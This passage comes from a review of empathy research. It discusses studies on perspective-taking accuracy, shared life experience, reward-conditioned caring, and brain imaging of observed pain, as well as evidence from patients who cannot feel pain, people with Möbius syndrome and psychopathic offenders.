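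| What the predictor did first | Answers predicted exactly, out of 20 | Correlation with the partner's answers | Answers the predictor thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 0.50 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 0.39 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 0.65 and 0.66 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 0.81 | 14.8 |

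Random guessing would give about three exact answers. Asking helped considerably, but only with statements the couple had discussed. Imagining made the average error significantly larger than in the control group, although the drop in exact answers could have been due to chance. People also judged their own accuracy poorly, as the last column shows. In *Through a looking glass, darkly*, a review of research on judging other minds, Epley and Eyal (2019) likewise conclude that perspective taking increases accuracy only in very specific circumstances, and they recommend asking.

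These results weaken the case for recommending simulation as a way to understand people, but they do not show that simulation is useless. The control groups were also trying to work out what someone else thought or felt. In the first experiment, they rated their efforts to take the other person's perspective at 4.1 out of 7, compared with 5.6 in the group instructed to do so. The experiments therefore measured the effect of telling people to simulate *more*. Imagining a partner's day also gives little information about preferences such as whether he would like to live in Paris.

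Simulation should work better when people have the right information to start from. In an experiment by Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017), participants guessed how someone had reacted to emotionally powerful pictures. They saw either a video of the person's face or the pictures themselves, and those who saw the pictures were much more accurate. A simulation theorist would expect this, since these participants could consult their own reactions to the pictures. But a theory-theorist could reply that the participants simply knew which pictures usually upset people.

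### Having been through it oneself

Someone who has had the same experience as the target should have unusually good material for a simulation. In *Giving birth to empathy*, Hodges, Kiel and colleagues (2010) tested this with videos in which twenty women who had recently had their first baby talked about their experience. Three groups of twenty women watched the videos: other new mothers, women pregnant with their first child, and women who had never been mothers.

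The closer a viewer's experience was to the speakers', the more concern she expressed for them. When the speakers later saw the viewers' responses, they also felt that women with closer experience had empathised more. But those women were no more accurate about what the speakers had been thinking and feeling. New mothers among the viewers also tended to project their own experiences onto the speakers.

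A comparison between two groups of twenty would usually detect only a large difference, so the study can't establish that experience has no effect on accuracy. Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020) made this criticism in *Different faces of empathy* and expected to find a benefit from experience in larger samples. They ran four studies with 803 participants in all. Participants watched women describe painful events from their own lives, such as finding signs that a partner was cheating, and rated how strongly each woman had felt each of ten emotions. The researchers compared these ratings with the women's own and asked participants how familiar the experience was to them.

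Participants who found the experience more familiar were less accurate. In the first two studies, this held only for participants asked to imagine how the speaker felt. Their accuracy was nearly half a standard deviation lower for each standard deviation increase in familiarity. For participants who imagined themselves in the speaker's situation, familiarity made no difference. Israelashvili and colleagues suggest that these participants were thinking about their own feelings anyway, whether or not they had been through anything similar. But if thinking about one's own feelings reduces accuracy, they should have been less accurate overall than the others, and they were not.

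The second study gives more direct evidence that attending to one's own feelings can reduce accuracy about another person's. The researchers asked half the participants to rate how they would feel in the speaker's situation before rating how she felt. These participants were somewhat less accurate about her feelings. They also rated her emotions as more intense, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy. Israelashvili and colleagues measured accuracy by the gap between the participants' ratings and the speaker's own, so a participant who recognised every emotion but overestimated its strength would score lower, as would one who mistook anger for guilt.

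Israelashvili and colleagues preregistered their predictions and analysis plans for the third and fourth studies, and found the same link with new videos. In the fourth study, participants who had been through something similar felt more personal distress after watching, which partly explained their lower accuracy. However, researchers can't randomly assign people to have had a divorce or a sick parent, so participants with those experiences may have differed from the others in other ways. Annenberg School for Communication's *Do Shared Life Experiences Make It Harder to Understand Others?* describes another study in which 77 people rated a speaker's emotions throughout her story. Those with similar experiences again understood her less well.

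People can understand new mothers without having been mothers themselves, or even paying much attention to the particular mother. Lewis, Hodges and colleagues found that people guessed new mothers' thoughts more accurately when their guesses fitted the stereotype of a new mother, especially if the mother's actual thought was also stereotypical. A viewer who assumes that every new mother is tired and delighted will often be right. Because such guesses do not depend on anything about the particular mother, a good accuracy score is not evidence that the viewer formed a simulation in relation to her.

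The new mothers who watched the videos had the opposite combination, more concern without more accuracy. *Empathy and correct mental state inferences both promote prosociality* reports an experiment in which participants made more generous decisions after emotionally negative videos than after neutral ones, and also after correctly inferring what the person in the video was thinking. The emotional videos had a very large effect and correct inference a medium one. Someone who wants help might reasonably care more about whether a listener is moved than whether the listener understands them exactly.

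### Do low scores count against matching?

Friends' guesses about each other are right only a third of the time, but this shows that empathy doesn't require a match only if the friends were empathising when they guessed wrongly, which accuracy scores don't measure. Someone predicting whether a stranger will laugh at a joke may feel nothing. De Vignemont and Jacob could say that most participants in these experiments were doing ordinary mindreading, and that their mistakes are therefore irrelevant to empathy.

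The argument also rests on a confusion between accuracy about thoughts and similarity of feeling. Suppose Ben is frightened of telling his daughter about his biopsy, and Ana guesses that he is frightened of the surgery. She would earn one point or none on Ickes's test. Yet she may be feeling fear, as he is, and a match usually requires only the same kind of feeling. People could therefore score 30 per cent on the test and still often match the other person's feeling.

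Some of the tests measure how accurately participants read faces, not how accurately they judge what someone actually feels. The smiles in Eyal and colleagues' experiments came from models who had trained the relevant facial muscles, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the kind of smile the model was making.

A better test would record, on the same occasion, what the target feels, what the observer feels, and what the observer thinks the target feels. Israelashvili and colleagues' second study came fairly close. It recorded the speaker's feelings, the participant's guess about them, and how the participant thought she would feel herself. But people can say how they would feel about a cheating partner without feeling it. Even with all three measurements, someone who thinks empathy requires matching feelings could say that the mismatched cases were not empathy. But if an experiment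 found that people who attended closely to the target, and based their judgement on their own feelings, usually felt something different from the target, this requirement would make empathy much rarer than people suppose.

Every test described here, except those with posed or acted answers, also treats the target's own report as the truth. A speaker may leave out an embarrassing thought, or make sense of her feelings only while watching the recording. In Israelashvili and colleagues' first study, the speakers rated their emotions about a year after making the videos. A therapist who correctly sees that a client's anger is partly shame, before the client does, would get a lower score.

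The same standard favours asking over imagining. A woman who asks her husband whether he is old-fashioned hears roughly what he will tell the experimenter a few minutes later, and the experimenter scores her prediction against that answer. This hardly matters for conscious opinions, which he presumably knows. If the question were whether he resented her promotion, she might predict his answer perfectly and still be wrong about whether he did. Asking may also bring partners' opinions closer together. Predictors who asked about every statement had opinions closer to their partners' than predictors in the control group did, and Eyal and colleagues suspect that some had adjusted their views during the conversation.

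### Learning to care about a character

In accuracy experiments, the experimenter tells participants whom to guess about, so researchers take for granted that each guess is about that particular person. The psychologists Yi Zhang and Leor Hackel tried to create a different kind of tie, in which one person's happiness comes to matter to another. They first presented the work at a conference, as *Learning Empathy Via Pavlovian Conditioning* (Zhang and Hackel, 2023). *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, the later paper in *Psychological Science*, covers four online experiments with 1,500 American adults.

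Wachtel describes the procedure in *How the Brain Learns to Care*, written for the University of Southern California. Participants watched a cartoon character go through everyday pleasures and misfortunes, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene, a number on the screen rose or fell to show that the participant had gained or lost. Some participants gained when the character was happy and lost when the character was unhappy. For others, the pairing was reversed.

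The researchers then showed participants new scenes with the same character and no rewards. Participants whose earlier rewards had coincided with the character's happiness reported stronger empathic feelings. They also worked harder to earn rewards while looking at the character's positive emotions. In the last experiment, participants knew the character's tastes and had to pick a digital gift card for the character. Sometimes picking the card the character liked meant losing points. Participants who had learned to associate the character's happiness with reward were more likely to pick that card anyway, or hesitated longer before picking another.

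The comparison is between two groups that learned opposite things, so it can't show on its own which group changed. Participants who profited from the character's falls may have come to care less, while the others stayed the same. A third group, whose gains and losses were unrelated to the character's feelings, would settle this.

The experiments can't show whether empathy requires a match, because a cartoon character has no feelings beyond those the story gives it. The participants came to value the character's welfare, which they could do without sharing its feelings, so their response also looks more like sympathy than empathy in de Vignemont and Jacob's sense. Hackel compares the process to Pavlov's dogs learning to salivate at a bell because it signalled food. The dogs did not care about the bell, so if the process were only this kind of learning, it would be odd to call the result empathy.

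### Conditioning or a modelled relation

Whether the comparison with Pavlov's dogs is fair depends on what the participants had learned to associate with reward. If it was the drawing of a smile, they would have acquired only a reflexive response. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* suggests that smiling faces and direct eye contact can work in roughly this way, making people more inclined to approach and help. Zhang and Hackel propose instead that people attach reward to another individual's mental state, whatever its outward sign.

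The new scenes give the proposal some support, because a participant who had merely learned to like the picture with the dog would have no reason to respond to a picture of something else. But the new scenes may also have included smiles. The gift cards are better evidence, because choosing one requires the participant to use a fact about what this character likes, which may differ from what the participant likes. That is a simple modelled relation. So conditioning probably gave the character's happiness its value, while the participant's model of the character determined what would count as happiness.

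A sharper test would use expressions that don't match the character's feelings. The character might smile politely at a disappointing present, or cry with relief. A participant with a reflexive response should be pleased by the smile, while one who had attached value to the character's happiness should prefer the tears of relief. Zaki and Ochsner describe an experiment whose method could be used for this. They showed participants silent videos of people talking about emotional events, with sentences that sometimes contradicted the expression. For example, someone might look happy while supposedly describing something bad. The participants' ratings showed whether they had relied on the expression or the sentence.

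The choice of gift also leaves some doubt about motive. A participant may pick the card because she wants the character to have something it likes, or from a habit of favouring whatever has accompanied the character's pleasure. Psychologists usually distinguish a goal from a habit by making the outcome worthless and seeing whether the behaviour continues. Experimenters could tell her that the character already has that card and can't use another. If she still chooses it, she is not responding to what the character wants.

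It is also unclear how specific the attachment is to one individual. A participant who has profited from a character's happiness may have learned to care about that particular character, or may have become more pleased in general when others do well. General changes in empathy do occur. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, people reported more empathy after watching others respond with empathy, and less after watching others respond without it. To show that the response is specific to one character, researchers need to include a second character whose happiness never benefited the participant.

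*Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others* reports an experiment in which participants went through a day in someone's life in virtual reality and then played games for money with a partner. Some experienced the partner's day, while a control group experienced a different person's. Only those who had experienced the partner's day became more inclined to take the partner's perspective, so the effect was tied to an individual. However, they did not behave any differently towards the partner in the games, and given Eyal and colleagues' results, being more inclined to take someone's perspective does not guarantee being right about them.

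People can also become attached to someone without any payment. In two studies, women watched another person receive painful stimulation, often at first and then rarely, and rated how close they felt to that person. Their closeness grew while the pain was frequent and did not fade when it became rare, much as attachment outlasted its cause in the reward experiments. *Connected in bad times and in good times* attributes the growth to prediction error, the difference between what an observer expects and what she sees. But feeling close to someone is different from empathising with her, since a person can feel very close to a friend and have no idea what is bothering her.

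The learning did not depend on understanding the target better in either case. Zaki et al. (2016) suggest how accuracy and attachment might develop together. Someone who gets feedback on her guesses about a particular person may learn which cues reveal his feelings, such as joking when he is worried. As she understands him better, she may also come to value both him and her ability to tell how he feels. Her attachment would then result from correcting her mistakes about him, whereas Zhang and Hackel's participants could become attached without finding out that they were wrong.

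## Brain measurements and patient studies

Accuracy scores measure what an observer believes about another person, but not what the observer feels. Brain scanning seemed to offer a way to measure those feelings. If seeing someone in pain put an observer's brain into much the same state as her own pain does, researchers could check for a match without relying on her own reports. Several laboratories reported results of this kind from the early 2000s, but neuroscientists still disagree about what they mean.

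### Mirror neurons and shared representations

In 1992, neuroscientists described the first mirror neurons, found in a part of the monkey brain that prepares movements. These neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it observes one. *Social Touch*, a review article, credits Goldman and Gallese with extending the idea to sensation. They hypothesized that someone who sees a hand stroke another person's arm maps the touch onto her own system for feeling touch.

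Researchers can rarely put electrodes into a human brain, so most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates activity in small blocks of the brain, called voxels, from changes in blood oxygen. When the same voxels respond to a person's own pain and to someone else's, many researchers infer a "shared representation", meaning that the person uses the same neural mechanisms to represent both.

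Each voxel in a brain scan contains thousands of neurons, and Zaki, Wager and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Anatomy of Suffering* that felt and observed pain could activate different neurons within the same voxel. Overlapping voxels are therefore not yet evidence of mirror neurons. Even if exactly the same neurons responded to both, they might represent something other than pain, such as the importance of what is happening.

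### A partner's pain

In the best-known early experiment, from 2004, Tania Singer and her colleagues scanned the brains of women whose partners were in the same room, and gave painful shocks sometimes to the woman and sometimes to her partner. An arrow indicated when he was receiving one, as Jacob describes, so she did not need to see his reaction. Her own shocks and the signal for his both activated the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, regions that neuroscientists associate with the unpleasantness of pain. The sensorimotor cortex, which helps to register where on the body a stimulus occurs, responded only to her own shocks. Women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires also had stronger responses in the insula and cingulate.

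This looks like the resemblance that defenders of matching require. The women apparently shared the unpleasantness of their partners' pain but not its location, like the mother in de Vignemont and Jacob's vaccination example.

But these regions respond to many things besides pain. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 imaging studies in which the anterior insula and the upper part of the anterior cingulate were among the regions most often active, whatever the task. Activity there is therefore weak evidence of pain. The women may have shared their partners' pain, or they may have been alarmed or paying close attention.

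### Patterns instead of regions

Krishnan and colleagues therefore looked at patterns of activity across the whole brain. A pattern gives each voxel a weight, and the weighted activity adds up to a single score. They used an existing pattern, the Neurologic Pain Signature, whose score rises with physical pain but not with harmless warmth, social rejection or the expectation of pain.

Twenty-eight participants felt three levels of painful heat on a forearm or foot, and at other times looked at photographs of injured hands and feet. On average, they rated the two as equally intense. The signature's score was higher for the strongest heat than for the weakest in every participant, but it was higher for the worst injuries than for the mildest in only 32 per cent, which was not reliably different from chance. A second pattern, which the researchers built from the responses to the photographs,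 distinguished the worst injuries from the mildest in every participant but did not reliably distinguish strong heat from weak. The photographs also engaged brain regions that people use when they think about others' thoughts and intentions.

The first pattern did not respond even weakly to the photographs, even though the researchers had told participants to imagine the injuries happening to their own bodies. This suggests that observed pain is not a fainter copy of felt pain. But the instruction also makes the experiment a rather poor test of empathy, because participants had no reason to think about the person whose hand was shown.

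The result also leaves open whether the two kinds of pain share something less specific. Zaki and four colleagues, including Singer and Krishnan's co-author Tor Wager, suggest that researchers stop asking whether empathic pain is "really" pain. Someone who hits her hand with a hammer feels pain in a certain place, of a certain strength and kind. She also feels discomfort and arousal, attends to her hand, wants the pain to stop, and learns to be more careful. Someone watching her might share only a few of these responses. A pattern trained to track the strength of heat on the skin could easily miss what they share.

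Zaki and colleagues propose identifying what felt and observed pain have in common by comparing brain responses to many different events. If the activity common to both also appears when people solve maths problems, it probably reflects arousal. If it appears when people see disgusting pictures or lose money, but not when they do maths, it probably reflects unpleasantness in general. The second result would matter for the match requirement. A mother who shares the unpleasantness of her son's pain has what de Vignemont and Jacob require, but if that unpleasantness is the same as that of losing money, her state would match his no more closely than it matches that of anyone else having an unpleasant experience.

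Later work has supported both sides. In 2020, researchers found a pattern of brain activity common to seeing injured limbs and seeing pained faces. According to *Empathic pain share common neural representations*, a summary by CANlab, one of the laboratories involved, this pattern did not respond to upsetting pictures without pain but did predict the pain people felt from heat. This conflicts with Krishnan's result, possibly because a pattern built from both limbs and faces leaves out whatever is specific to pictures of injured limbs. Confirming this would require running both methods on the same people.

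Soyman, Bruls and colleagues (2022), in *Intracranial human recordings reveal association between neural activity and perceived intensity*, used electrodes inside the insula to record activity more precisely than fMRI allows. The activity varied with how much pain observers thought another person was in. This is good evidence that the insula is involved in judging pain, but an observer can track changes in someone's pain without feeling any herself. In 2025, *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* still described the field as divided. Some researchers think the shared activity represents pain, others think it represents arousal or unpleasantness, and others deny that shared representations of pain exist.

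### Changing the observer's own pain

Brain activity that accompanies empathy may not contribute to it. To find out whether an observer uses her own pain system when empathizing, researchers have to alter that system and see whether her response to others changes.

Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, persuaded 49 of 102 participants that an inactive treatment was a powerful painkiller, a belief that reliably reduces pain. Participants then received electric shocks or watched another person apparently receive them. Compared with the control group, the placebo group rated their own shocks as less painful by 0.79 standard deviations. They also rated the other person's shocks as less painful, by 0.52, and less unpleasant to watch, by 0.44. The placebo group had less activity in the left insula and the middle of the cingulate, both when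 receiving shocks and when watching them.

In a second experiment, 50 people went through the placebo procedure, and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors through which the body's own opioids relieve pain. With naltrexone, the placebo no longer reduced participants' own pain or their response to the other person's pain.

These are among the best results in favour of simulation, but they are awkward for anyone who thinks a simulation has to match the other person's state. The researchers had told participants that the treatment did nothing for the other person, so his shocks supposedly hurt as much as ever. Participants who felt comfortable themselves still underestimated his pain. Their own state affected their judgement of his, much as Ana's knowledge of the scan affects her idea of how Ben feels. So the evidence that people use their own pain system to judge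 someone else's pain comes from a case in which doing so misled them. A defender of matching can reply that Rütgen and colleagues describe the result as *less* empathy, as one would expect if empathy declines as the match gets worse.

A mistake in ordinary reasoning could also explain the ratings, without simulation. A participant who finds the shocks mild may conclude that the shocks themselves are mild, and overlook that the person she is judging has not had the treatment. Such a mistake would not so easily explain why naltrexone restored the response, unless the participant first noticed that her own shocks hurt again and reasoned from that.

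Another worry is that the placebo dulls unpleasant feelings generally. Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues (2021) found that it also reduced people's response to unpleasant touch, both on their own skin and on someone else's, which suggests that some of the effect is general. But naltrexone, which had blocked the placebo's effect on pain, did not block its effect on touch, so part of the mechanism may be specific to pain.

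Studies have not always reproduced the behavioural effect. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) relieved pain in one of each participant's hands and found no corresponding drop in empathy for pictured injuries to hands. *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022), another preregistered experiment, compared 45 people who had the placebo with 45 who did not. The placebo group put less physical effort into sparing another person pain, but the groups did not differ in empathy.

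In the most recent of these experiments, *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* (2026), Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm tried to remove the influence of participants' expectations. They gave 35 people naltrexone on one day and an inactive pill on another, and told them that both pills improved the scanner's signal. The researchers predicted that naltrexone would make shocks hurt more. Instead, participants on naltrexone rated their own shocks as less painful and the other person's shocks as less unpleasant to watch. Their estimates of how much pain the other person felt did not change significantly.

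Braunstein and colleagues take this as partial support for a shared mechanism, since the participants' own pain and their distress at someone else's changed in the same direction. A successful prediction would have been stronger support. If the result holds up, it also suggests that people do not depend on their distress to estimate another person's pain, because the distress fell while the estimate stayed about the same. That would count against De Vignemont and Jacob's view that an empathiser becomes aware of someone's pain through the shared feeling. However, the effects on participants' ratings of their own pain and of the other person's did not differ significantly, so the estimates may have fallen slightly too.

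All the placebo studies described here come from one group in Vienna. Braunstein and colleagues say that the studies have not yet been replicated elsewhere, although other researchers have reported similar effects with the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports a related effect with hypnosis.

### The cotton swab and the needle

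In most of these experiments, whatever hurts the target would also hurt the observer. An observer who merely reacted to the shock or needle would therefore look the same as one who had thought about the person receiving it. Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety distinguished these two responses in *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?* (2010).

Twenty-four volunteers looked at photographs of hands and arms, each with either a hypodermic needle going in or a cotton swab touching the skin. According to the cover story, the photographs came from two groups of patients. One group had tinnitus, a ringing in the ears, and felt needles and swabs normally. The other had a rare neurological disease that made a soft touch hurt and a needle feel like a painless touch. Before each block of twelve photographs, participants read which group they were about to see, and they had to imagine vividly what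 the patient felt. They then rated the patient's pain on some trials, and on others judged whether the expression on a face fitted what the patient was feeling.

Lamm and colleagues analysed 23 of the volunteers, using only the photographs of hands. Participants rarely got the faces wrong:

| | Needle | Cotton swab |
|---|---|---|
| **Tinnitus patients** | Painful: 3% wrong | Painless: 0.6% wrong |
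| **Neurological patients** | Painless: 8.7% wrong | Painful: 2.7% wrong |

When participants saw pictures of the neurological patients, the swab activated their insula and cingulate more than the needle did. A reflexive response to the sight of a needle would have produced the opposite result, and a swab doesn't look painful, so the response must have depended on what participants believed about the patient. The activity largely overlapped with their response to needles in the tinnitus patients, and no region responded more strongly to the unusual pain than to the ordinary kind.

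But participants' own reactions had not disappeared. A painless needle produced more activity in the insula and cingulate than an equally painless swab on a tinnitus patient. Participants also rated the needle as slightly more painful, and reported more personal distress when they looked at examples again after the scan. Parts of the frontal lobes associated with self-control and with thinking about people unlike oneself were also more active. Lamm and colleagues suggest that participants were suppressing their own aversion to needles. One of these frontal regions did become more closely coupled with the insula and cingulate, but such coupling cannot show which region was influencing which.

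Lamm and colleagues tracked the eyes of 23 other people to check whether participants might have avoided the needles by looking away. These people looked at the painless needles for about as long as at the painless swabs.

A participant could thus look at a picture, judge correctly that the patient felt nothing, and still be distressed. Her judgment would be accurate even though her own feeling didn't match the patient's. Simulation theorists can readily describe this as an observer's own response leaking into a simulation that she has otherwise adjusted to the target.

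Even the response to needles may not have been automatic. In a separate run, participants looked at needles and swabs only to spot physical oddities, such as a needle without a tip. The needles produced no detectable activity in the regions associated with pain, even by a very lenient statistical standard. Apparently, participants responded to a needle only when they were also considering what it would feel like. But these pictures appeared for only 0.8 seconds, compared with between 2.4 and 6 seconds in the main experiment, so participants also had less time to react. *What Are You Feeling?* (2007), an earlier study by the same researchers and Howard Nusbaum, also examined how responses to injections depend on what viewers attend to and what they believe about the injection.

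Jacob cites the experiment with the swabs as evidence that empathy is not an automatic response that people have to inhibit. He says participants showed activity in the regions for unpleasantness when a swab touched the patient, but not when a needle went in. This oversimplifies the results of Lamm and colleagues, who found that the painless needle did activate these regions. The run with the physical oddities supports Jacob's conclusion better than the comparison he relies on.

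The experiment raises a difficulty for the match requirement, because there were no neurological patients and the swab hurt no one. If empathy requires a resemblance to the target's actual state, then nobody empathised with the pain from the swabs, however vividly they imagined it. Jacob's version of the pain laboratory, in which B feels nothing, raised the same difficulty.

The experiment shows that beliefs about the target can determine the response, but it is weak evidence that the response depends on a relation to a particular individual. Participants learned about two kinds of patient, so they could get through a block by remembering that swabs hurt and needles don't, without thinking of any individual. Researchers could test for such a relation by introducing two named patients with opposite sensitivities, mixing their photographs, and announcing halfway through that one had recovered.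 Participants who were keeping track of individuals should change their response to that patient only.

### An unidentified hand and an unfair player

Alessio Avenanti and his colleagues studied a response that seems to involve no particular person. They used magnetic pulses to stimulate the part of the brain that controls the hand, and measured how strongly the hand muscles reacted. According to Jacob, when participants watched a needle sink deep into someone's right hand, the corresponding muscle in their own right hand reacted less strongly. Participants knew nothing about whose hand it was. Jacob concludes that they were automatically bracing for pain in the same place on their own bodies, as the sister does in the vaccination scene, and he classifies this as contagion.

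The muscle response matches the needle's location more closely than the women's feelings did in Singer's experiment, but it includes less of what most people mean by empathy. If Jacob's interpretation is right, a close bodily match can occur without a modelled relation. In Lamm's experiment, by contrast, participants had to know something about the patient to respond appropriately to the swab.

Jacob concludes more generally that contagious pain mainly involves the sensory side of the pain system and empathetic pain the unpleasant side. Michael and Fardo reject this division in *What (if anything) is shared in pain empathy?* Contagious fear and sadness are unpleasant and have no obvious bodily location, so it would be strange if contagious pain were mainly sensory. They also doubt that Avenanti's participants were experiencing contagious pain, since the participants could see that the needle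 was in another body. Their simpler explanation for why sensory regions respond in only some experiments is that Singer's participants saw an arrow, whereas participants in other experiments saw the injured part of the body.

Lamm's results favour Michael and Fardo here. When participants imagined the pain of a tinnitus patient with a needle in his hand, activity increased in the part of the somatosensory cortex that responded to touch on their own hands, and it increased more than it did for the neurological patients' pain. Because participants were trying to imagine what a patient felt, de Vignemont and Jacob can hardly treat every bodily response during such an attempt as mere contagion.

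Singer and her colleagues found in 2006 that the response to another person's pain also depends on how the observer feels about that person. Participants played a game for money with two people, one of whom played fairly and the other unfairly, and then watched both receive painful shocks. In men, but not in women, activity in the insula and cingulate was lower when the unfair player was in pain than when the fair player was. The men also showed more activity in regions associated with reward, especially if they said they wanted revenge.

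These men had no reason to think that the shocks hurt an unfair player less. They presumably knew about his pain as well as they knew about the fair player's, but they shared it less. They had formed a relation to him in particular, since they distinguished the two players and remembered how each had behaved, but the relation was hostile. De Vignemont and Jacob cite this finding in support of their care condition. It fits the relation requirement at least as well, because a man who enjoys a cheat's punishment is attending to a particular individual, and his feeling is certainly about that individual. The relation requirement alone therefore doesn't exclude his pleasure from empathy. The obvious addition is a requirement that his feeling stand in for the cheat's, which pleasure at the cheat's pain does not do.

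### When part of the machinery is missing

A scanner shows what is active during empathy. Patients who lack some part of the machinery can show what empathy does without.

A few people are born unable to feel pain. A strict simulation theory predicts that they should understand other people's pain poorly, because they have no pain of their own to reuse in simulating it. Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues tested this in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The patients rated the pain in verbally described situations much as other people did, and they were about as ready to see pain in a face. But when they watched videos of painful events in which the victim did not visibly or audibly react, they gave lower and more variable pain ratings than the control group and felt less aversion.

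An observer's own experience of pain is useful when she can see an injury but no reaction, because she then has to draw on that experience to supply the feeling. When a face shows the feeling, she apparently doesn't need to have felt pain herself. Zahavi would expect the result with the faces, and simulation theorists would expect the result with the silent videos.

Some patients compensated. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, but the control group showed no such relationship. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in medicine, reports that when Danziger and his colleagues scanned patients in 2009, observing pain activated the anterior insula and the cingulate in both patients and controls. According to The Psychologist, empathy scores also correlated, in the patients only, with activity in regions near the midline that people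 use to take another's perspective.

Activity in the insula and cingulate is not a sure sign of pain, since it appeared in scans of people who have never felt any. If these patients empathise with people in pain, as Danziger and his colleagues think, a match cannot require the feeling of pain itself. It might still require unpleasantness, because the patients have felt fear, grief and disappointment. Similarly, *Pain suffering and the self* describes how people born without a limb are distressed by pictures of injury to that body part, and how the pictures activate their anterior insula, even though they have never had any sensation in the missing limb.

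Lipps thought that an onlooker understands an angry face by imitating it. People with Möbius syndrome, who are usually born with paralysed faces, cannot do this. Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto tested 37 of them for *Facial mimicry is not necessary to recognize emotion* (2010), and found that they recognised facial expressions about as well as a matched group without paralysis. These people lack the outward movement and the sensations it would produce, but their brains might still prepare a smile that their faces cannot make. The result therefore counts against Lipps's mechanism more than against unconscious simulation. The study also tested only recognition, not shared feeling.

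Other people seem to simulate too much. Osborn and Derbyshire showed images and short films of injuries to a large group of healthy people, and roughly a third reported actual pain in response to at least one. An extract from their work, published by the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), reports that these responders showed activity in both emotional and sensory brain regions associated with pain, while people who felt nothing showed very little.

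Here the simulation is complete, and the responders match an injured person more fully than most observers do, but it is much less clear that they empathise more. Someone who feels a stab in her own ankle when a footballer breaks his may be too absorbed in her own pain to think about him. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* proposes in its title that such people may differ in how sharply they separate themselves from others. On that account, separating themselves less sharply improves the match but weakens their relation to the other person.

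Psychologists have often presented psychopathy and autism as opposites. On this view, a psychopath knows what others feel but does not share it, while an autistic person shares others' feelings but has trouble working out what they are. The evidence is less clear-cut. *Pain Processing in a Social Context* links strong psychopathic traits with weaker activity in the anterior insula and the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and cites a study in which people with such traits could also bear more pain. Reduced sensitivity to pain cannot fully explain why psychopaths feel little for others, because people born unable to feel pain can still be moved by a pained face.

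Harma Meffert and colleagues, in *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (2013), scanned psychopathic offenders as they watched videos of one hand touching or hurting another. Their brain responses were weaker than other people's when they merely watched, but the difference shrank considerably when the researchers asked them to empathise. The men apparently lacked the inclination to simulate others' feelings more than they lacked the ability.

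Alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions, is common among autistic people, but many do not have it, and some people who are not autistic do. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues adapted Singer's method for *Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia but not autism* (2010). In both autistic and non-autistic participants, more alexithymia went with a weaker insula response to the pain of someone close to them, and autism itself made no difference to the response.

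Alexithymia affects the step in Goldman's account at which a simulator recognises her own state. A person with alexithymia might share a friend's fear quite accurately but know only that she feels bad. Her feeling would match his, and she would be attending to the right person, but she still couldn't say what he feels. The weaker insula response suggests that her difficulty may begin earlier, with the feeling itself, but the insula responds to too many things for this evidence to be conclusive.

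### What the scans cannot decide

Michael and Fardo also question de Vignemont and Jacob's conjecture that an observer attributes pain to someone else because her own has no definite location. They ask what this inference could add, since in all the relevant experiments the observer already knows who is in pain from seeing the needle or the arrow. Her response also varies with what she knows about the other person. So her understanding that the pain is the other person's could just as well come before her feeling as result from it.

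Their main objection is that the brain data fit more than one account of what empathisers share. Loud noises, strong but painless vibrations and sudden flashes all activate much of the "pain matrix", the regions that researchers had associated with pain. Perhaps these regions register *salience*, how much something stands out as important. Suppose Jim has hurt his hand and Sue empathises with him. The injury is salient to Jim, and if Sue takes his perspective, it becomes salient to her too. Her insula would then respond because she is attending to the same thing as Jim, whether or not she feels anything like his pain. On this interpretation, Jim and Sue share an intentional object, the injury, as Goldie and Gallagher think empathisers do, but need not share a feeling.

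Michael and Fardo recommended that researchers first isolate brain activity specific to pain, and mentioned the pattern that Krishnan and colleagues later used. Krishnan's finding that this pattern does not respond to observed injuries counts against the view that observers share pain in full. The finding does not help decide whether they share an unpleasantness or an object. It is also what we would expect if Zahavi is right that empathisers need not share anything.

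The swab experiment also leaves open whether observers are responding to what matters to the target or sharing how the touch feels. A cotton swab that hurts a patient is both unpleasant to him and the most important thing in the picture. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a target for whom a touch is important and welcome. They could tell participants about a patient who lost all feeling in her hand in an accident and is now noticing a swab on her skin for the first time in years. If the insula and cingulate respond to her swab as strongly as to one that hurts, they are probably responding to what matters to the target. If the response is much weaker or has a different pattern, observers are more likely to be sharing how the touch feels to her.

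## Observations of infants and animals

In the swab experiment, Lamm and colleagues could tell volunteers that a soft touch hurt a patient, and then ask how much. Babies and rats cannot understand such an explanation, or report what they feel or whom the feeling is about. Researchers instead swap one target for another, change what the target needs, or remove the cue that usually signals the need, such as a cry, and see whether the observer's behaviour changes. A reflexive response should depend only on the cue. An observer with a modelled relation to the target should respond differently when that individual needs something different, and might keep trying to help after the crying stops if the need remains.

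### Innate or learned matching

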